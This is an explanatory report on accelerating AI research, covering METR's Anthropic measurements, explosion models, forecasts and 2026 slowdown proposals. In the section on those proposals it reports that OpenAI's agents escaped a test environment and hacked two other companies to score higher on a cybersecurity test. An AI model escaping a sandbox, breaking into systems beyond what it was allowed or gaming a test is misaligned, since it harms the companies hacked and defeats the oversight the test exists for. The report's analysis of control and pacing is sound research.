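METR's best-known measurement is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. To measure it, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. The recent acceleration in time horizons could therefore be real or a statistical accident.

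The companies' own tests have the same problem. AI developers publish a *system card* with each important model, describing its abilities and risks. On the forum LessWrong, wunan shared a summary of an Anthropic system card, which said that scores on all of the company's tests of AI research ability were close to the maximum. Evaluators can't use a test that nearly every new model passes to distinguish a good research assistant from an excellent one. They have therefore started measuring how fast a laboratory is progressing, because that measure has no maximum.

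### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed estimate of this kind comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

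The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

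METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also notes that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI is improving at messier work, including much of research.

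Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help its competitors. METR was free to describe its highest-level conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, so it is unlikely that Anthropic suppressed an unwelcome answer. But readers still have to rely on METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says had several plausible explanations.

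The share due to AI is the least certain number. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it is below half. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. This research compute is separate from the compute for training finished models, which METR considered. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the speed of progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46, so AI would account for 46 per cent of the gain.

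Tadepalli's objection affects how far one can extrapolate, because Anthropic can put more copies of a model to work much faster than anyone can build data centres. It doesn't show that AI contributes little, since the additional compute would be less useful without AI to design and run the extra experiments.

Anthropic's estimates have moved in the same direction as METR's. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its model Mythos Preview that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of the company's progress and helped mainly with engineering. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and suspected that this was too high, but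 allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

Anthropic watches for this kind of acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

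All this is much closer to the research-driven route than to the simple-program route. The systems are general, each one follows a slightly weaker version that people already used, and they need enormous compute. According to Udinmwen, coding agents for OpenAI's heaviest users cost as much as $23,000 a day.

### Mathematics ahead of other fields

In 2026 general AI systems proved theorems that expert mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. That year OpenAI's agents failed at most tasks involving complex inference code, work its engineers do as part of their job. A system can therefore be superhuman in one field of research well before it matches people in another, and there may never be a moment when AI is equal to a human researcher at everything. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that AI's abilities could stay uneven even within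 mathematics for a long time.

A computer can check a proof, but other kinds of mathematical work are much harder to judge, and the verdict can come too late to serve as a reward in training. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson in 2026, they discussed how it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough. For example, Bernhard Riemann described a general geometry of curved spaces in 1854, but physicists had little need for it until Albert Einstein used it in his theory of gravity sixty years later.

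AI research includes work that resembles finding a proof and work that resembles inventing a new geometry. Making a calculation run faster is the first kind, since a computer can measure the result within minutes. Deciding that language models were worth a billion dollars, before anyone had built a useful one, was closer to the second. Most decisions in a laboratory fall between the two, because a small experiment can give a partial answer within a few days.

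The success in mathematics also suggests that judgement may be easier to automate than it seems. To find a long proof, a system has to decide which intermediate results to aim for and when to give up on an approach. Models appear to have learned to do this well, even though their training checked only whether the final proof was correct. Similar training might work for research ideas that a company can test on small models. It would work less well for ideas whose value appears only at full scale, as much of the Transformer's did.

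### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI has set public dates for automating its research. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it was making strong progress towards the second.

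OpenAI wrote the definition and made the measurements itself, and "intern" could mean many things. The November figure of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours measures what agents finish on their own, so it is compatible with the announcement. A system that needs an occasional correction could fail that test and still complete a three-day project with someone directing it. Many human interns also need such direction. So OpenAI has probably met its first target as it defined it. The second is quite different, because a researcher in the ordinary sense has to form good research questions and notice when a project isn't worth continuing.

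### Forecasts of an automated researcher

METR's estimate greatly changed some people's forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They predict when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive, meaning roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is a somewhat higher bar than matching a typical human researcher.

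All of them now expect this in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at almost every kind of mental work before 2028. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

They take METR's report to imply that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Counting 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. They then use several methods to estimate what will happen next.

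| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement at a steady rate | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

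The full model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the effect of automation on further progress. It also usually assumes that AI's research judgement had matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with what the companies say about their staff's role, though a company might well keep choosing its own priorities even if an AI could do so equally well.

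These methods are less independent than the table suggests. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the authors. If AI's true contribution is closer to Tadepalli's estimate, several of the dates would all move later. Extending the automation index also assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first quarter, but they are probably harder.

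The group's earlier model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. The model may have been badly wrong, or the new estimate may be too high. Since METR would accept a total acceleration as low as 1.3, it seems reasonable to shorten the forecasts less than if 1.7 were an exact measurement. The forecasters examine several possible faults in their model but reach no firm conclusion.

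In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says METR's result did not surprise him, because the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

The researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give a much longer forecast in *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). They compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which involved far more than additional horsepower. Agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time, and each change depended on others. Erdil and Besiroglu expect very capable AI systems to be only one of many parts of a similar transformation.

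They made that forecast before any of the 2026 measurements, and their argument is stronger for the whole economy than for AI research. A laboratory can reorganise its work around AI within months, without waiting for new laws or new cities. But research, like the economy, has parts that depend on one another. If AI writes code ten times faster while chips and human attention grow slowly, the supply of chips and attention will limit progress. The companies will then need AI that can supervise other AI and get more out of each experiment.

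## The Forethought model: would automated research accelerate itself?

If AI takes over all the research at an AI company, progress should speed up at first because there will be many more researchers. But it might not keep speeding up, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple economic growth model to work out which effect would be stronger. They assume that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so all further progress has to come from better software, which here includes training methods, data and scaffolds.

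The AI workforce could be very large. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, per day. An AI agent produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that lasts up to eight hours. If each agent were as good as an expert and needed no more computing power than today's agents, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

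Eth and Davidson suggest that the first AI able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software made them more efficient.

### The growth equation

Let *S* be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it can do on a fixed set of chips. Let *R* be all the research effort that has ever gone into it. Eth and Davidson assume that

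*S* = *k* × *R*^*r*

Here *k* is a constant and *r* is the *returns to research*, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient.

Doubling *S* requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.

While people do the research, the effort per month depends on how many of them the company employs. Once AI does it, the effort per month is proportional to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. So after each doubling, the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work, but there are twice as many researchers to do it:

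time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = time for the last one × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each takes longer.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months there are two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If it takes six, they need three months. Research gets harder in both cases, but its difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the second.

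The following table starts from a first doubling of six months.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | About three weeks | 26 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | Over seven years | 321 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes just over two years in the first case and almost 27 in the last, although *r* differs by only about a factor of two.

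Eth and Davidson think software efficiency was doubling roughly every six months when they wrote, and they guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, every time in the table shrinks to a sixth, and ten doublings at *r* = 1.5 take 4.4 months. Even at *r* = 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last, the first five take only about ten months and make the software 32 times as efficient.

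If *r* stayed at 1.5 forever, efficiency would become infinite after 29 months. The acceleration would end before then, because there is a limit to how efficient software can become on a fixed set of chips, and *r* has to fall towards zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to be just above human level. They expect the first AI that can do all the research to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave plenty of room for improvement.

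Nobody knows how much room there is for software to improve. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* based its estimates of the limits mainly on interviews, its author explains in the comments. The author also accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allowed for, and that very dramatic explosions should have had a higher probability.

### How researchers estimate *r*

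Researchers can estimate *r* from past human research by comparing how quickly software improved with how quickly cumulative effort grew. For example, the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If cumulative effort had doubled every 12.6 months, *r* would be 12.6/9, or 1.4.

Epoch AI's more careful statistical analysis also gives 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It measures effort by the number of people who published papers in the field. Eth and Davidson collected this and several other estimates.

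| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a way to find the best plan within fixed limits | 1.1 |
| Training of image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing the typical algorithm's improvement of 28 per cent a year by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7 per cent a year, which gives 4. None of the estimates is for language models, and three of the fields don't normally use deep learning.

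Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Scaffolds and other improvements made after the main training might double *r*, and so might improvements that let AI do new things, so their best guess for *r* is 1 to 4. They lower this range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips, because the data come from years when researchers' stock was growing.

The threshold of 1 is exactly in the middle of that range in proportional terms. The adjustments are also judgement calls, and any one of them could move *r* across the threshold. The analysis shows that a software intelligence explosion is plausible, but it gives little reason to think one is much more likely than not.

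A later analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, as Chan and colleagues report. The 90 per cent range for one area runs from 0.4 to 2.7, and only one of the three ranges lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

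One weakness is that the method counts authors. If many of the ideas that improved image recognition came from people in neighbouring fields, the count leaves out their work. This biases *r* whenever those fields grew faster or slower than the one under study.

### Improving something as clever as oneself

Brian Tomasik, whose argument about machines that learn to read came up earlier, has a more general objection. He thinks it is harder to improve something as clever as oneself than something simpler. An engineer can understand nearly everything about a pump, but an AI designing its own successor can't understand it as fully.

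In the model, this would mean *r* falls when AI reaches the level of its designers. The historical data can't rule that out, because every estimate comes from people improving software that was much less capable than they were. A drop from 1.5 to 0.7 at human level, for example, would not show up in the past data on image recognition.

However, people have always improved language models without completely understanding them, by changing the training procedure and testing the result. An AI researcher could do the same, and its successor's training code might be only a little more complicated than its own. A company would also have millions of AI researchers working on the problem, rather than one mind trying to understand its equal.

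The weakness in this reply is that a large number of researchers may not make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

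### More researchers and better researchers

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is the amount of research that AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can perform. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

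Improving efficiency alone isn't enough, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. At Tadepalli's value for how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would make total research output about six times what people could achieve alone. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Improving capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more tasks and could do less of each.

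Each kind of progress has its own *r*, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates capability returns from the growth in METR's time horizons and takes the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but 85 per cent of the fastest fifth led to one. Estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by about a factor of ten, so better measurements would be especially valuable.

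An *r* just above 1 would also speed up progress less than the word "explosion" suggests. In the simple growth equation, if the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 49 months at *r* = 1.07, compared with 60 months at *r* = 1.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes a more favourable view of capability. He points out that the standard model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and doesn't include AI becoming more intelligent. He treats the model as something like a lower bound, because automated researchers could also work on making themselves cleverer whenever that was more useful. His view differs mainly because of the starting point. A lack of ability holds everything else back until AI can do every research task, after which greater ability is a bonus.

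### Experiments and the supply of chips

Automated research needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to test their ideas. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute for experiments, which may be the most serious obstacle to acceleration. If a company had a million AI researchers but could run only a hundred large experiments a month, most of the researchers would be waiting for results.

Greenblatt's formula for the speed of progress, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, shows how much this could matter. Suppose *r* was 1.5 in a period when labour and compute grew together. If only labour grows, *r* falls to 0.55 × 1.5, or about 0.83, and progress slows instead of accelerating.

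But better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Labour and the number of experiments then grow together, and *r* returns to 1.5. So *r* depends heavily on whether researchers can keep learning from experiments that stay the same size, even as their best models grow.

The formula also assumes that extra labour always helps at least a little. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1 and compute stays fixed, adding labour can increase speed only up to a maximum. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, calculates this maximum on the assumption that labour and compute start out equally important.

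| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. They argued that if the value were similar in AI research, a software intelligence explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold.

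Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. In the underlying data, the ratio of workers to machines typically varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could change the ratio of labour to compute many thousandfold. The data also cover the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers much cleverer or faster at thinking. A clever researcher can stop a hopeless experiment early or design one that answers three questions at once, but there is less scope for this on a washing-machine production line.

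Davidson also thinks a maximum below ten times today's speed is implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do so much with existing chips. They could find faults before a run started, optimise every part of the software, or work on scaffolds, which need little compute to test. Only one of these approaches has to keep working for progress to continue. These arguments are reasonable, but the maximum speeds come from Davidson's judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has measured them.

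A sceptic could answer that small tests won't replace the important experiments, which are close in size to the largest models. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which is good evidence that progress doesn't depend on large experiments alone. But researchers had more compute for smaller experiments every year. With a fixed stock of chips, any increase in the number of those experiments would have to come from better software.

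Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at leading AI companies, and their result depends on the same issue. If experiments of any size count equally, labour appears to be a good substitute for compute. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, labour appears to be a poor substitute, and a software intelligence explosion looks impossible. The data are patchy and involve a lot of guesswork, so they can't show which assumption is right.

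Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, likewise considers it crucial whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the Transformer's advantage appeared only at large scale. Automated researchers would have to recognise, from small tests, which of a thousand new designs will be the best at a larger size, which is harder than predicting how a familiar design will perform at that size.

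Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute might not hold progress back much until the later stages. He very tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. That increase takes almost 17 doublings, so a much smaller but still dangerous explosion could be considerably more likely.

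### Training time

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and AI researchers can't use a better successor until it is ready. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the *generation time*. He shows that progress can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Suppose every generation takes three months and is four times as efficient as the last. Efficiency then doubles every six weeks, which is very fast but steady. If the gains grow from fourfold to eightfold and then sixteenfold, progress accelerates, but there are still only four generations a year. If each generation instead takes a tenth less time than the one before, an unlimited number would fit into 30 months.

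Eth and Davidson suggest ways to shorten training. If better methods make training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. The company could also improve a model after its main training, or give it a better scaffold, without retraining it from scratch. So they expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

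That seems right as long as there is much waste left to remove. But a company that uses part of every gain to save time makes smaller improvements in its models, and no training run can take zero time. Ord expects progress to stop being faster than exponential once developers can no longer shorten the loop. By then AI could already be far beyond human level.

### Work that cannot be done in parallel

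A thousand researchers usually achieve less than a thousand times as much as one, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Economists allow for this by raising the amount of labour to a power, *λ*. If *λ* is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress ten times as fast.

Estimates of *r* from past research already reflect some of this duplication, so *r* = 1 remains the threshold for acceleration, but progress accelerates more slowly when *λ* is low. Each doubling takes 2^(*λ* × (1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. If *r* = 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 38 months at *λ* = 0.5, compared with 26 months at *λ* = 1.

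This affects a forecast by Chan and colleagues, who include Eth, Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives *λ* = 1.4 and *r* of about 1.4.

A *λ* of 1.4 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. With the same *r*, a tenfold acceleration takes almost two years if *λ* is 1 and closer to four if *λ* is 0.5. But the forecast is cautious in starting from today's pace and leaving out the initial boost from millions of new AI researchers.

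No one has tested these formulas on such large increases in labour. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked them mainly against growth of a few per cent a year. If some problems have to be solved one after another, a company with 20 million AI researchers might gain more by making each one think faster than by adding another 20 million.

### From years to months

Davidson's earlier compute-centred model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, predicts that takeoff will last years, not days, with a central estimate of about three years. Takeoff begins when AI could do a fifth of the mental work in the economy and ends when it could do all of it. Getting from start to end requires a large increase in effective compute, which developers achieve by spending more money, using better chips and improving the software. AI speeds up the work on chips and software as it takes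 over more tasks.

The two models are compatible because the earlier one ends at about the point where Eth and Davidson's begins. Together, they describe several years in which AI takes over more and more of the work, followed by a period in which progress might accelerate to a doubling every few weeks or days.

Companies would also keep adding chips during that period. Constant percentage growth in the number of chips each year can't make progress accelerate indefinitely when *r* is below 1, but it can keep progress from slowing toward zero. At *r* = 0.7, with chips doubling every year, software efficiency would eventually settle into doubling about every five months.

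Hardware could also have feedback loops. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which it helps produce more of them. Both are likely to start more slowly than the software loop, because factories take years to build.

Eth and Davidson emphasise that their analysis doesn't depend on any sudden jump in ability. At *r* = 1.5, with a first doubling of one month, the first four doublings of efficiency take about 30, 24, 19 and 15 days. The tenth, four and a half months after the start, takes less than four days. At every level along the way, a working system helps to produce a slightly better one.

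Automated AI research could therefore produce a very fast takeoff without a simple program or a discontinuity. The takeoff would start with a general system that already matches human AI researchers and enough chips to run many copies of it.

In this model, a company would have direct evidence that *r* was above 1 if each doubling took less time than the last while the stock of chips stayed the same. It could see this after three or four doublings, but at the pace in this example, the tenth would then be less than two months away.

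## The 2026 proposals to slow automated AI research

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, AI company employees argued that people may have only a few months to react once automated research starts to accelerate, so anyone who wants to be able to slow it down has to prepare beforehand. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models. Amodei was one of them, and the total later reached 1,386.

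The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they don't call for an immediate one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies want outside help. All of them might prefer a slower race, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself.

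### Amodei's plan for a law

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry control the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a law with five parts. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes many of the provisions, and Parekh's second article summarises others:

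- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they started to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
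- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. An agency could make the wait longer.
- The government would block models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei proposes the wait to prevent "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their own successors without any human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He doesn't object to using AI for routine jobs such as filtering data, which companies have long done.

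annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a similar rule could operate. During training, a developer would save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and file a digital fingerprint of each with an auditor. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety tests. The rule would apply once a checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Without that comparison, a company could put twenty slightly better models to work in a row and claim that none was a big enough improvement to count.

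### Anthropic's own delays

As one of two smaller first steps, Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's main reasons are to protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may extend the delay.

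After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Its staff can immediately use the model for safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time such measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that group's model, so the two sets of results in the table are not independent.

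| Measure | AI Futures Project | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days in the AI Futures estimate) | About 2 months later and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

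The six-week delay gains little because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the model that starts training in January can use all of them. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the forecasting model predicts.

A wait before using each new model has more effect, but the company can still use its previous model in the meantime. Suppose the previous model makes research twice as fast as people alone, and the new one would make it three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of human research instead of 180. It then makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days with the new model. The total delay is longer than 20 days only because the company must wait again for each later model.

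Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and a 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. But these estimates measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even though it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

### Whether the measures would work on each route

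Every part of Amodei's plan requires the government to know who is building the dangerous AI, and most parts have other requirements too. The table compares a large company whose AI does AI research with a small team that has found an efficient new algorithm, as in Byrnes's scenario.

| Measure | What it requires | Large company | Small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A known developer that can see the danger coming | Feasible | Early versions may look harmless |
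| Outside testing | A weaker model to test | Each model has a predecessor | Nothing impressive to test until very late |
| Evaluators on site | A known developer | Feasible | Nobody knows which team to visit |
| Power to block training | A visible training run and time to decide | Runs take months in large data centres | A run might take weeks on ten chips |
| Wait before use in research | A series of models that help to build each other | Slows the loop | One model may be enough |
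| Limit on compute | A large cluster | Slows progress | The team stays far below the limit |

The large company meets all of these conditions, although the time to react could be short. METR's measurements at Anthropic are a good example of the warning this route can give. Lifland and colleagues calculated from them that AI was already speeding up research as much as the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted for five months later. But METR could take these measurements only because Anthropic let METR's staff in. A law requiring access would make such warnings much more dependable.

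The small team would escape nearly all of the measures. Amodei's law wouldn't apply to it, because the team would be far from the frontier until the end. annawang's rule wouldn't stop it either, because the rule exempts models below a minimum level of ability and allows a developer to keep training a checkpoint during the wait. In Byrnes's fastest case, an AI could go from below that minimum to superintelligence within a week, before anyone had used it.

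Byrnes is therefore broadly pessimistic about existing efforts to delay or regulate AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that people need to work out how to align a brain-like AI, and how to test it safely, before that kind of AI seems relevant at all. If they wait until it looks dangerous, they may have almost no time left.

The measures would be more useful if a large company's AI researchers discovered the simple core. Evaluators would already be at the company, and the wait would stop the company from immediately using the new system to design a better one. But existing tests might work poorly on a new kind of AI, and the wait would not stop the company from running thousands of copies on other work.

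### Limits on hardware

Even on the research-driven route, rules about hardware could go out of date quickly. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or on testing models that exceed a certain amount of training compute. Suppose a law covers every model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If software then becomes 1,000 times as efficient, a developer can train an equally capable model with 10²³ operations and avoid the law. Eth and Davidson recommend continuously monitoring companies' research and evaluating the most powerful systems they use internally, both of which on-site evaluators could do.

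By contrast, a limit on the compute a company uses for research slows the feedback loop itself. In the simple growth equation, halving the compute halves the number of AI researchers, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long. If *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling would otherwise take six months, ten doublings take 52 months instead of 26. Each doubling still takes less time than the last, so a fixed limit slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, the limit would have to become stricter as software improved.

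Amodei considered such a limit in September but now prefers thresholds based on ability, which reward companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers limits on research compute. He supports letting the government block dangerous models, but thinks disputes over individual decisions are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is so immature.

### The objection of regulatory capture

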